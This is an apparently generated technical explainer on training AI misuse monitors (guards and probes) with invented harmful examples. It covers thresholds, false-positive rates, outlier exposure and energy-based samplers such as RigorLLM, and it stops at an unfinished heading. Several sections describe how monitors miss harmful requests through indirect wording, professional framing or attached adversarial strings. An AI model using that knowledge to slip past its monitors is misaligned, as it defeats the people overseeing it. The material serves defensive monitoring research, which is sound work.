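# Generating unseen harmful examples to train AI misuse monitors

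## Monitors, rare harmful requests and the case for invented examples

A misuse monitor is a classifier that flags suspected misuse in an AI system's traffic. Its input may be users' requests, the system's responses, or the underlying model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for running a monitor, which is that current training methods do not make a model refuse harmful requests reliably enough.

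Two monitor designs are common. A guard is a separate language model that reads text, so every exchange requires running a second model. A probe is a small classifier that works on the protected model's activations, so it reuses computation that model has already done. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe with only about 350,000 trainable parameters that they built for the company Reflection AI.

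Guards and probes both learn from labelled examples. Harmless examples are plentiful, but harmful ones have to be collected or written. Monitors tend to do worst on the tail, meaning harmful inputs that are rare or absent in the training data but could plausibly occur in use. To address this, developers can invent harmful examples to train on. They can sample them from a mathematical score, ask a language model to write them, train an attacking model to search for them, or reword existing examples. It is much less clear whether the resulting monitors catch misuse that nobody had thought of, or how to test whether they do.

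### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A monitor gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$ and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Two rates describe what happens at that threshold:

$$\text{recall}(\tau) = P(s(x)\ge\tau \mid x \text{ harmful}), \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = P(s(x)\ge\tau \mid x \text{ harmless}).$$

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the monitor flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold $\tau$ raises both. Developers usually fix the FPR and accept the resulting recall, because false alarms can interrupt legitimate work. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, scored 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and used only those scores to set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the prompts.

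Strict false-positive targets leave few prompts for setting the threshold. Of 10,000 harmless prompts, 100 lie above a threshold that flags 1%, but only ten lie above one that flags 0.1%. With so few, chance alone can move the true rate about a third away from the target. Production systems still need strict targets. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated classifiers at Anthropic to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

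An FPR applies only to the set of harmless inputs it was measured on. For that predecessor, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives an FPR of 1.50% on the chemistry questions of one academic test and 26.05% on those of a harder one. Changing the protected model also changes the FPR. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze probes and their thresholds, set for a 1% FPR, and replaced the underlying models with updated versions. In the worst case, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts restored the target rate without new labels.

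Across those main comparisons, the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a standard summary of a monitor's quality. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged but can still push many harmless inputs over a fixed threshold.

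Even with a freshly set threshold, a monitor can have a high AUROC and poor recall. The ROC curve plots recall against FPR as $\tau$ is loosened, and the region below 1% FPR covers one hundredth of the horizontal axis, so it can add at most 0.01 to the area. A monitor that caught nothing up to 1% FPR and everything beyond it would have an AUROC of 0.99 but would be useless at the threshold its developers use.

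Real monitors show a milder form of this. Karne found that the guard model WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on 647 indirectly worded harmful requests, but flagged 54% of them at a 1% FPR. Alfano and colleagues tried six monitors on 1,000 harmful cybersecurity requests from an outside test, and all six had an AUROC of about 0.95 or 0.96. At thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the monitors caught between 53% and 71% of the harmful requests and flagged between 0.13% and 2.4% of the outside test's harmless requests.

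Some researchers therefore use measures that give more weight to low false positive rates (FPRs). Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, compute the area under the ROC curve only between 0.1% and 10% FPR, on a logarithmic axis. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares a monitor with the protected model's own refusals, with the monitor's threshold set so that both produce the same number of false alarms.

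### One million requests

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Of these, 80 are of familiar kinds, and the monitor flags 98% of them. The other 20 are of rare kinds, and it flags 30% of them. Its false positive rate is 1%.

| Requests | Number | Share flagged | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar | 80 | 98% | 78.4 | 1.6 |
| Harmful, tail | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |
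| Harmless | 999,900 | 1% | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Total recall is about 84%, and 14 of the 15.6 misses, nearly 90%, are rare kinds of request. Perfecting the monitor on familiar requests would catch at most 1.6 more, while raising recall on rare ones from 30% to 60% would catch six more. Recall on a test set of only familiar kinds would be 98% both before and after the improvement on rare ones.

The last row is the constraint on everything else. The monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms for its 84 catches, so somebody who reviewed the alerts would open roughly 118 harmless requests for each harmful one. The general formula for precision, the share of flags that are correct, appears in Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. With $\pi$ as the harmful share of traffic,

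$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{recall}}{\pi\,\text{recall} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Here $\pi$ is 0.0001 and precision is 0.8%. Abbasi and colleagues studied attacks that were less rare and still found that most alerts were false. When 2% of sessions were attacks, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6%. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions were hard negatives, meaning they looked like harmful ones.

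The effect of new training data on the FPR therefore matters a great deal. If invented examples raised tail recall to 60% but also raised the FPR from 1% to 1.1%, the monitor would catch six more harmful requests and raise 1,000 more false alarms. Comparing an old monitor with a new one is of little use unless both run at the same FPR. Cascades reduce the problem somewhat. Cunningham and colleagues use a first monitor that needs little compute to send about 10% of traffic to a better one, and a false alarm at that first stage uses more compute but interrupts nobody.

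The 20 tail requests and the 30% are assumptions. Nobody can directly count the harmful requests of unrecorded types, but statisticians can indirectly estimate the probability that the next harmful request belongs to such a type, which they call the missing mass. The example also treats all misses alike, though a miss does little damage when the protected model would have refused the request anyway.

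### Three degrees of novelty

A harmful request can be unfamiliar in several ways. Suppose the training data contain a request for help forging a doctor's sick note. A new request may have the same aim but different wording, such as asking for a letter from a clinic that would account for a few days' absence. It may use a new framing or strategy, such as presenting the note as a prop for a play or spreading the task over several innocent-looking steps. Or it may involve a new kind of harm, such as writing a batch of false reviews of a rival café when the training data contain nothing about deceiving customers.

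Wording alone can cause a guard model to miss a harmful request. Karne wrote each of 647 requests at three levels of bluntness, keeping the intent the same. At a single threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and 15% of the indirect ones.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests guard models on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new prompts that use professional framings. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard on the public prompts, scored 91.0% on those and 33.8% on the new ones. Sampling error on 145 prompts is about eight points either way, far too little to explain the drop. Framing may not explain all of it, because the new prompts are also less explicit and a guard's developers may have trained it on public prompts.

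Results on new kinds of harm are mixed. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a guard trained without four risk topics did about as well on three of them as a guard trained on all topics, but its accuracy dropped to 62.2% on the fourth, copyright violations. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports that some specialised monitors detected 0% of harmful requests in whole categories, including malware and hacking, even when the requests were direct and undisguised.

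These experiments used different monitors and thresholds, so their results can't be used to rank the three degrees by difficulty. They do give reason to doubt that a new kind of harm is always harder for a monitor than new wording. Inputs can also be unfamiliar in ways the three degrees don't cover. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones.

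### Training on stand-ins for the unknown

Machine-learning researchers trained models on stand-ins for unknown inputs well before chatbots needed monitors. In adversarial training, for example, they search for inputs that the current model gets wrong and add them to the training data with correct labels. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy did this for image classifiers in 2015.

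The other line is outlier exposure, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They wanted a classifier to notice inputs unlike its training data without knowing in advance what those inputs would be. They took a large auxiliary dataset of outliers, kept it separate from the anomalies used in testing, and minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[H(U; f(x'))\big].$$

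The first term is the ordinary loss for assigning a normal input $x$ to its class $y$. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $U$ and the classifier's output on an outlier $x'$. This term is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes, so training makes the classifier unsure about outliers, and low confidence then signals an outlier. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, the false alarm rate on normal posts fell from 42.4% to 4.9% when the detector was set to catch 90% of anomalies. A classifier of house numbers could detect emojis as outliers after exposure to ordinary photographs.

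The choice of outliers mattered. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generative model worked less well than real, varied photographs. More variety helped up to a point. Moving from 10 to 30 classes of outlier raised a precision-based score from 78.5% to 85.1%, but moving to 50 added almost nothing. In the text experiments, processing the outliers to resemble normal text helped a good deal, because otherwise the network could rely on superficial cues.

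Misuse monitoring is a harder case. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) notes that the method struggles when normal data are highly diverse or anomalies are very subtle, and both are plausibly true of a general assistant's traffic. A monitor must also avoid flagging text that is unusual but harmless, so merely unusual text cannot serve as a harmful example.

An invented example therefore has to be plausible enough that a real user might send it, actually harmful, and unlike the existing training data, since otherwise it adds little. A light rewording of a known request easily meets the first two requirements, but the monitor may well catch it already. Random strings are unlike anything in the data, but nobody would send them.

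The least obvious risk of making synthetic examples more novel is that they stop being harmful. In the policy that Alfano and colleagues apply, purely defensive techniques are always harmless and purely malicious ones always harmful, but dual-use techniques such as network scanning are harmful only when used for a harmful purpose. If a generator (the process that produces the synthetic examples) makes a request less recognisable by removing signs of its purpose, it may remove what made the request harmful.

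In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) measured how well text written by a language model can stand in for unseen data. They trained a detector on one category of unethical behaviour plus these stand-ins, and set its threshold to accept 95% of texts from the known category. The detector never mistook mathematics or programming problems for that category. It did mistake 56% and 66% of texts in two sets from neighbouring harm categories, compared with 22% and 51% for a detector trained on real samples of those categories. The stand-ins worked least well for texts close to the known data, where much real misuse is likely to lie.

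### The generation loop

Most methods fit into one loop: generate examples, filter them, label them, train on them together with harmless data, and recalibrate the threshold.

Generation starts from a written policy, a list of harms, or seed examples, which are harmful examples that are either real or written by hand. Alfano and colleagues began with two public catalogues of hacking techniques, turned the techniques into goals, and had an attacking agent pursue each goal against the protected model in a real or simulated computer environment. Unusable examples are then filtered out. Abbas and colleagues discarded texts that were invalid, repetitive, low-quality, too long or too short.

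A conversation generated with a harmful aim may end in a refusal, which a monitor that reads responses should not flag. Labels therefore cannot simply copy the generator's intention, so Alfano and colleagues split each conversation into short stretches and labelled each one separately. This gave them about 234,000 harmful and 807,000 harmless stretches for training. More than half of the training conversations came from real deployment, and these were harder for the monitor than the synthetic ones.

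The harmless data need as much thought as the harmful data. Karne fine-tuned a guard on harmful requests at all three levels of bluntness alongside ordinary harmless prompts, and the guard flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless requests. It had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Replacing the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless ones rewritten in the same three ways reduced the figure to 1.1%.

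Generators can also leave telltale patterns in the data they produce. In one synthetic benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues examined, the string "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training records and 5% of attacked ones. A simple word-counting detector reached an AUROC of 0.999 on that benchmark but only 0.52, about chance, on a different one.

Recalibration comes last because retraining changes the monitor's scores, so the old threshold no longer gives the same false positive rate. Karne reset the threshold of every fine-tuned guard so that it flagged 1% of the same 10,000 harmless prompts. The developer can then repeat the process, aiming the generator at whatever the new monitor misses.

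### Who labels the new examples

The existing monitor is unsuitable for labelling new tail examples, even though it is the cheapest option. The monitor in the million-request example recognises 30% of harmful tail inputs, so given 1,000 new ones, it would label 300 harmful and 700 harmless. Training the next monitor on those labels would teach it to pass the same 700. If the developer instead kept only the examples the old monitor flagged, the remaining 300 would be ones the old monitor could already catch.

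Keeping only the examples that the old monitor passes is more promising, since they include all 700 real misses. But they also include every harmless generated text, so someone has to separate the two. People can do this slowly, or the developer needs a labeller that is better than the monitor.

Alfano and colleagues use more computation on the labels. Their labeller, a language model, works through a fixed set of policy questions in several calls. When an answer is uncertain, the procedure adds more specific questions or follows both possible answers, and it assigns a label only if every path leads to the same verdict. This helps explain why a tiny probe detected 93.1% of harmful stretches while Kimi K3, a general language model that made a single call per stretch, detected 72.7% at thresholds set to the same 5% target. However, stretches with conflicting verdicts stay unlabelled and are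 excluded from both training and testing, so 93.1% is recall only on the cases where the labeller's paths agreed.

The better labeller can be the same model, given room to reason. Martin and Roger had a model reason about each item before judging it, trained the same model to reach those verdicts in a single token without reasoning, and repeated the cycle five times. Without any true labels, the model performed nearly as well as one trained on them. The method works because the model judges better when it reasons first, so its reasoned verdicts can be used to improve its quick ones. It does not help with mistakes the model still makes after reasoning, which probably include failing to recognise some kinds of harm.

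## Sampling from an energy function

In the first step of the loop, generation, the developer can begin by listing what a good harmful example should be like. The developer turns each requirement into a numerical score and combines the scores into an energy function, which is low for wanted texts and high for unwanted ones. A sampling algorithm then generates texts at random, producing low-energy texts most often. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) developed a way to do this with language, for harmless tasks such as filling in the middle of a story. *RigorLLM* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to train part of a misuse monitor.

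In principle, the developer can ask for texts that are plausible, harmful and unlike anything collected so far. RigorLLM's formula instead favors texts that resemble the collected examples. Some later methods favor texts that differ from known data, which makes it harder to be sure the samples are plausible and harmful.

### From requirements to probabilities

Write each requirement as a function $f_i(x)$ that is higher the better the text $x$ meets it, and give it a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$. The energy and the probability of each text are

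$$E(x) = -\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x), \qquad p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} e^{-E(x')}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The relative probability of two texts depends only on the difference in their energies, so a text with energy 3 is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as a text with energy 5. A text that fails one requirement badly enough is unlikely no matter how well it meets the others.

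Suppose one requirement is the log-probability that a language model assigns to the text, with weight one, and $f$ is the only other requirement. In the formulation of Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, the result is

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{LM}}(x)\, e^{\lambda f(x)}.$$

This is the language model's distribution, reweighted towards texts that score well on $f$. At $\lambda = 0$, the samples are ordinary text from the model. As $\lambda$ increases, they score higher on $f$ but become less ordinary.

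Sampling is hard because $Z$ is a sum over all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ texts of 20 tokens, which is too many to add up. Generating the text from left to right doesn't avoid the problem, because the correct probability of the next token depends on the energies of every possible continuation.

### Langevin steps

Sampling algorithms get around $Z$ by starting from some $x$ and changing it repeatedly at random, with rules chosen so that in the long run the chain visits each region as often as $p$ requires. Langevin dynamics is a version that uses the gradient. Since $Z$ does not depend on $x$, it disappears when we differentiate:

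$$\nabla \log p(x) = -\nabla E(x) - \nabla \log Z = -\nabla E(x).$$

Each step moves a little way down the energy gradient and adds random noise:

$$x^{(n+1)} = x^{(n)} - \eta\,\nabla E(x^{(n)}) + \epsilon^{(n)}, \qquad \epsilon^{(n)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 2\eta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $2\eta$ is the variance of the noise.

One example is a single number $x$ with energy $E(x) = (x-3)^2/2$. The target distribution is a bell curve with mean 3 and variance 1, and the gradient is $x - 3$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the noise has variance 0.2, or a standard deviation of about 0.45. Four steps from $x = 0$ might go as follows.

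| Step | Current $x$ | Move down the gradient | Random move | New $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | +0.30 | +0.36 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.66 | +0.23 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | +0.26 | +0.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.33 | +0.17 | +0.18 | 1.68 |

After a few dozen steps the chain has forgotten its starting point and wanders around 3. How widely it wanders depends on the noise. Each step multiplies the distance from 3 by $1-\eta$ and adds noise of variance $s^2$, so the long-run variance $v$ satisfies $v = (1-\eta)^2 v + s^2$, which gives

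$$v = \frac{s^2}{2\eta - \eta^2}.$$

The target variance is 1, which requires $s^2 = 2\eta - \eta^2$, or almost exactly $2\eta$ when the steps are small. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, write the same rule as a gradient step of $\epsilon/2$ with noise of variance $\epsilon$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a noise variance of exactly $2\eta$, the finite step size makes the variance 1.05 instead of 1. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) covers, corrects such errors by sometimes rejecting a proposed step. The rejection rule uses only ratios of probabilities, so $Z$ cancels there too.

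If the noise shrinks while the step size stays the same, the chain stops sampling from the target. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the example's long-run standard deviation is 0.02 instead of 1, so nearly every sample lands within 0.05 of the minimum. The chain is then mostly optimising, and a developer who wanted varied examples would get near-copies of one.

Langevin chains also have difficulty moving between separate modes, or regions of high probability, as *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) notes. Scaling the noise correctly doesn't solve this. Requests to forge a sick note and requests to write false café reviews probably form separate regions, with mostly nonsense between them. What a chain finds therefore depends heavily on where it starts, and one that starts among the sick notes may never reach the reviews,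 even when the energy function assigns both the same energy.

### Soft text

Words are discrete, so the energy has no gradient with respect to them. Qin and colleagues therefore replace the token at each position with a vector of scores, one for every word in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so a position might hold 70% "clinic" and 30% "surgery". The language model receives the average of the word embeddings weighted by these probabilities, which makes the energy a smooth function of the scores. Langevin steps then adjust every position at once, so requirements about the end of a text can influence its beginning.

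Their fluency requirement compares each soft token with the language model's prediction for that position:

$$f_{\text{flu}}(x) = \sum_t \sum_v p_{\text{LM}}(v \mid x_{<t}) \log \text{softmax}(x_t)_v.$$

This is a negative cross-entropy, and it is highest when the soft token equals the model's whole prediction. If the model gives "clinic" and "surgery" 50% each, a soft token with the same split has a cross-entropy of 0.69, while one that is 99% "clinic" has 2.31. So blends score higher than definite words on this requirement whenever the model is undecided. At the end, COLD turns the result into real text by taking the language model's $k$ most likely tokens at each position and picking the one with the highest soft score.

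In one of its main experiments, COLD ran 2,000 steps of size 0.1, with the noise level $\sigma$ typically falling from 1 to 0.01. Qin and colleagues describe this schedule as a move from exploration to optimisation. They also cite Welling and Teh for the claim that the procedure converges to the intended distribution, but in Welling and Teh's method the step size shrinks together with the noise. If $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, as it is in RigorLLM's version, sampling from the intended distribution with a step size of 0.1 requires a $\sigma$ of 0.45, and COLD's has fallen to 0.1 by step 500. For the remaining three quarters of the run, each chain mostly settles into a nearby energy minimum, so any variety among the samples comes largely from where the early noise sent each chain.

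Du and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that the continuous distribution over soft sequences need not resemble the distribution over real texts, even when both use the same energy formula. They tested this on a toy language with two words, where the correct distribution can be computed exactly, and COLD's limiting distribution was far from it. They then built samplers that propose real words and use a rejection step to reach the intended distribution. In their experiments, these samplers generally produced text that was more fluent and met the requirements better. A monitor developer may not need samples in exact proportion to $p$, but the gain in fluency matters because implausible text makes a poor training example.

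In practice, the requirements trade off against each other. When given keywords to use in a sentence, COLD included 94.5% of them, compared with 91.0% for a specialised search method, but human raters scored its fluency at 2.07 out of 3, compared with 2.53 for the search method. In COLD's story-completion task, removing the requirement to share keywords with the ending raised the grammar rating from 4.17 to 4.54 out of 5 but lowered overall coherence from 2.83 to 2.69.

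Sampling was also slow. One sample took about 34 seconds with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a graphics card of the time, so 10,000 would have taken nearly four days. Trained samplers such as GFlowNets, which learn to generate texts with probability proportional to a reward, move most of that computation into training.

### RigorLLM

Yuan and colleagues wanted to fill gaps in a small collection of harmful prompts. They took 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories from HEx-PHI, samples in eight more categories from OpenAI's moderation dataset, and a sample in one more category from ToxicChat, a set of real users' chatbot prompts. For harmless data, they used 1,000 general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA and 80 prompts from the chatbot test MT-bench.

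For each of the 20 harmful categories, the procedure is as follows.

1. Start a soft sequence and compute its embedding $e_x$. The encoder is Llama Guard, an early guard model, and the embedding is its internal state at the last token.
2. Compute the fluency requirement above, with Llama 2 7B as the language model.
3. Compute a similarity requirement, which is the sum of the cosine similarities between $e_x$ and the embeddings $e_{y_1}, \dots, e_{y_n}$ of the category's collected examples.
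4. Take Langevin steps on the combined energy, with noise that follows a schedule.
5. Store the final embedding as a new example of the category, without turning it back into text.

Skipping decoding avoids COLD's decoding errors, but it also means no person or labelling model can read the new examples to judge whether they are plausible or harmful. Each example takes the label of its target category.

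A nearest-neighbour classifier classifies a new prompt by the labels of the $k$ closest stored embeddings, which include both real and generated ones. Because the embeddings are internal states of Llama Guard, the classifier is in effect a probe on that model. Before classification, the system appends to the prompt a fixed "safe suffix" optimised to counteract adversarial strings, and uses a language model to paraphrase and summarise the prompt. It averages the nearest-neighbour probabilities $p_{\text{knn}}$ over all the versions, does the same for Llama Guard's own predictions $p_{\text{llm}}$, and combines the two averages as $\alpha\, p_{\text{knn}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{llm}}$. The system classifies the prompt as unsafe when the total probability of the harmful categories exceeds a threshold.

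Yuan and colleagues tested the system on the other 1,551 prompts of the moderation dataset, 522 of them harmful, and on 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, 223 of them toxic. They report the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold) and the AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Higher is better for both.

| Monitor | AUPRC, moderation dataset | AUPRC, ToxicChat | F1, moderation dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
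|---|---|---|---|---|
| RigorLLM | 0.841 | 0.869 | 0.791 | 0.749 |
| Llama Guard | 0.816 | 0.798 | 0.738 | 0.609 |
| OpenAI moderation API | 0.836 | 0.716 | 0.765 | 0.221 |
| Perspective API | 0.757 | 0.636 | 0.695 | 0.267 |
| NeMo Guardrails | – | – | 0.579 | 0.513 |

RigorLLM scores highest in every column. Its AUPRC lead over OpenAI's system on the moderation dataset is 0.005, which could easily be due to chance with 522 harmful prompts. Its lead on ToxicChat is much larger. The F1 scores exaggerate some gaps because Yuan and colleagues left the two APIs at a default threshold of 0.5. For example, OpenAI's system ranks ToxicChat prompts fairly well but has an F1 of 0.221 there.

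They also attached adversarial strings from two automated attack methods to 100 direct harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. RigorLLM flagged 99% to 100% of the requests under every attack. Llama Guard flagged 84% of the plain requests and 65% to 79% of the attacked ones, and NeMo Guardrails fell from 94% to between 47% and 66%. The two APIs flagged 6% or fewer even without an attack, so their low scores under attack are weak evidence about their robustness.

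### What the generated embeddings contributed

Good results for the whole system could come from any of its parts. Yuan and colleagues removed the parts one at a time.

| Version | AUPRC, moderation dataset | F1, moderation dataset | Attacked requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.841 | 0.791 | 99–100% |
| Without nearest-neighbour part | 0.835 | 0.765 | 72–81% |
| Without Llama Guard's verdict | 0.813 | 0.731 | 99–100% |
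| Without paraphrases and summaries | 0.832 | 0.723 | 99–100% |
| Without safe suffix | 0.842 | 0.784 | 96–100% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier clearly matters under attack. But removing it removes both the collected and the generated examples, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. A classifier with only the real examples, including the 330 HEx-PHI instructions, might also flag nearly everything in AdvBench, since HEx-PHI and AdvBench both consist of harmful instructions. The evaluation lacks a comparison with the same classifier using only real examples, at the same false positive rate.

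A plot in an appendix gives some evidence that the samples help with ordinary moderation, since AUPRC rises with the number of generated examples per category. On the moderation dataset, though, the full system's AUPRC is only 0.006 higher than that of the version without the nearest-neighbour part. The plot also does not cover the attacks, where the nearest-neighbour part made a large difference.

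The attack test contains no harmless prompts, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. This matters because a strange string can by itself raise the score a monitor gives a prompt. When Yuan and colleagues lowered the Perspective API's threshold to 0.2, it flagged 38% of the plain requests and 72% of the same requests with one of the adversarial strings attached. Without harmless prompts that carry the same strings, nobody can tell how much of RigorLLM's detection comes from recognizing harm. Its harmless examples from HotpotQA are also mostly quiz questions, so an ordinary instruction might have few harmless neighbours.

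The similarity requirement is the main reason to doubt that the method reaches the tail. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of collected example $i$, scaled to length one, and $u_x$ for that of the sample. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \cos(e_x, e_{y_i}) = u_x \cdot \sum_{i=1}^n u_i.$$

The right-hand side depends on the collected examples only through their sum, which points in their average direction. So a sample at the centre of the category best meets the requirement, however spread out the real examples are. If two known examples lie in a plane at angles of 0° and 60°, a sample at either one scores 1.5, and a sample halfway between them scores 1.73. A new kind of request at 150° would score −0.87. Noise and the fluency requirement scatter the samples somewhat, but this term pulls them all towards the middle of the developer's existing examples.

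Filling in the middle can still be useful because it gives a nearest-neighbour classifier more harmful points around known requests. This may help it recognise those requests when they are reworded or have a string attached. Neither main test is suited to showing a broader benefit, since both test sets come from sources that also supplied training examples.

### Asking for distance

To look for novelty, a developer could reverse the sign of the similarity term. That would work badly, because the term has a single best direction and its reverse does too: samples would gather opposite the category's average. Penalising closeness to the nearest known example avoids this:

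$$E(x) = -\lambda_1 f_{\text{flu}}(x) - \lambda_2 f_{\text{harm}}(x) + \lambda_3 \max_i \cos(e_x, e_{y_i}).$$

A sample can now reduce its energy by moving away from known examples in any direction, as long as it stays fluent and harmful.

A one-dimensional case shows the price in plausibility. Put the known examples at $x = 0$, where text is also most plausible, and let plausibility fall off as $e^{-x^2/2}$. Add a repulsion of strength $r$ around the known examples:

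$$E(x) = \frac{x^2}{2} + r\,e^{-x^2/2}.$$

When $r$ is 1 or less, the energy is lowest at $x = 0$, so weak repulsion does not move the most likely sample. Above 1, the minimum splits into two, at $x = \pm\sqrt{2 \ln r}$, where plausibility is $1/r$ of its peak. Putting the minima at $\pm 2$ takes a repulsion of 7.4, and samples there are 14% as plausible as the known examples. Putting them at $\pm 3$ takes a repulsion of 90, and samples there are about 1% as plausible.

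Labels also become less certain. Suppose the known example is the forged sick note. Moving away from it in one direction might lead to a request to alter the date on a parking permit, and in the other to a request for advice on telling an employer about a real illness. The energy above is the same at both minima, so half the new "harmful" examples would be harmless.

The term $f_{\text{harm}}$ is supposed to prevent this, but it needs a score that works on unfamiliar requests. A score from the existing monitor would steer the sampler away from the tail inputs that the monitor misses. A slower labeller could check the samples afterwards, but it would need readable text, and RigorLLM's samples are embeddings rather than text.

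### Distance with a label check

*GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the bank Capital One that generates readable text and checks it. One stage stays close to known examples, and the other moves away from them.

In the first stage, Rad and colleagues fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B to write a text of a named category from a target vector, which is the sum of an existing text's token embeddings. The training loss adds a distance penalty to the usual cross-entropy:

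$$\mathcal{L} = \text{cross-entropy} + \alpha \sum_i w_i \lVert t - e_i \rVert, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert t - e_i \rVert}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert t - e_j \rVert}},$$

where $t$ is the target and $e_i$ is the embedding of output token $i$. The weights favour the tokens closest to the target, so the penalty is small as soon as one token is near it. The model cannot recover the original text exactly from a sum, and Rad and colleagues rely on this for variation. The sum also ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same target. Unlike COLD, the model writes real tokens from the start and needs no Langevin chain for each text.

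In the second stage, a language model transforms each known example, called an anchor, according to a list of instructions. An embedding model then checks that the new text's similarity to its anchor is below a threshold. Another language model checks that the new text still belongs to the anchor's category and follows at least one instruction. If a check fails, the second language model explains why and the first tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The threshold acts as the repulsion term, and the category check acts as $f_{\text{harm}}$.

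The distance check compares a text only with its own anchor, so a text that passes could still be close to another known example in the dataset. The category check also keeps every text within the developer's existing list of categories, so new kinds of harm could appear only within those categories. The experiments used four broad ones, such as "illegal activities".

Rad and colleagues trained classifiers on the anchors alone, on the anchors plus the first stage's texts, and on the anchors plus both stages' texts. RigorLLM lacks this comparison. They report that the added data significantly improved performance on two benchmarks, BeaverTails and WildGuard. The anchors came from the same benchmarks, so the improvement is on sources already represented in the training data.

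### Low-density regions for images

Image researchers have gone further in sampling away from known data. *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates artificial outliers for the kind of training that Hendrycks and colleagues did with real photographs. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step to make an image. At each step, *GOOD* nudges the image toward something an existing classifier rates as less familiar.

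They had two measures of unfamiliarity. One is an energy computed from the classifier's raw score $f_k(x)$ for each class,

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)},$$

which is high when no class scores well. Gao and colleagues moved images up this gradient, the opposite of an ordinary Langevin step. The other measure is the distance from the image to its $k$-th nearest training image in the classifier's internal features. The diffusion model kept the results looking like pictures, and a prompt naming a known class kept the starting point near the normal data.

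The size of the nudge determined whether the samples were useful. Images too close to the normal data were hard to tell apart from it, while images too far away were so easy to separate that the classifier learned only a loose boundary. Gao and colleagues mixed samples from 25 combinations of two step sizes rather than looking for one best setting. This takes little extra effort and would also apply to text.

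The tests used a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, and the error rate was the share of outliers that also passed as normal. The original classifier let 48.7% through. Training on the guided samples cut this to 30.8%, and a new detection score cut it further to 17.7%. The best earlier generation method in the comparison let 33.9% through, so most of the improvement over it comes from the new score. That score adjusts to how much the test images as a whole differ from normal ones. If only one request in ten thousand were harmful, traffic as a whole would hardly differ from normal traffic, so the score would barely adjust.

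Labeling is also much easier in this setting, because a distorted hen can count as an outlier just by being unlike the normal hens. Being unusual isn't enough to make a chatbot request harmful.

### Simulated activations

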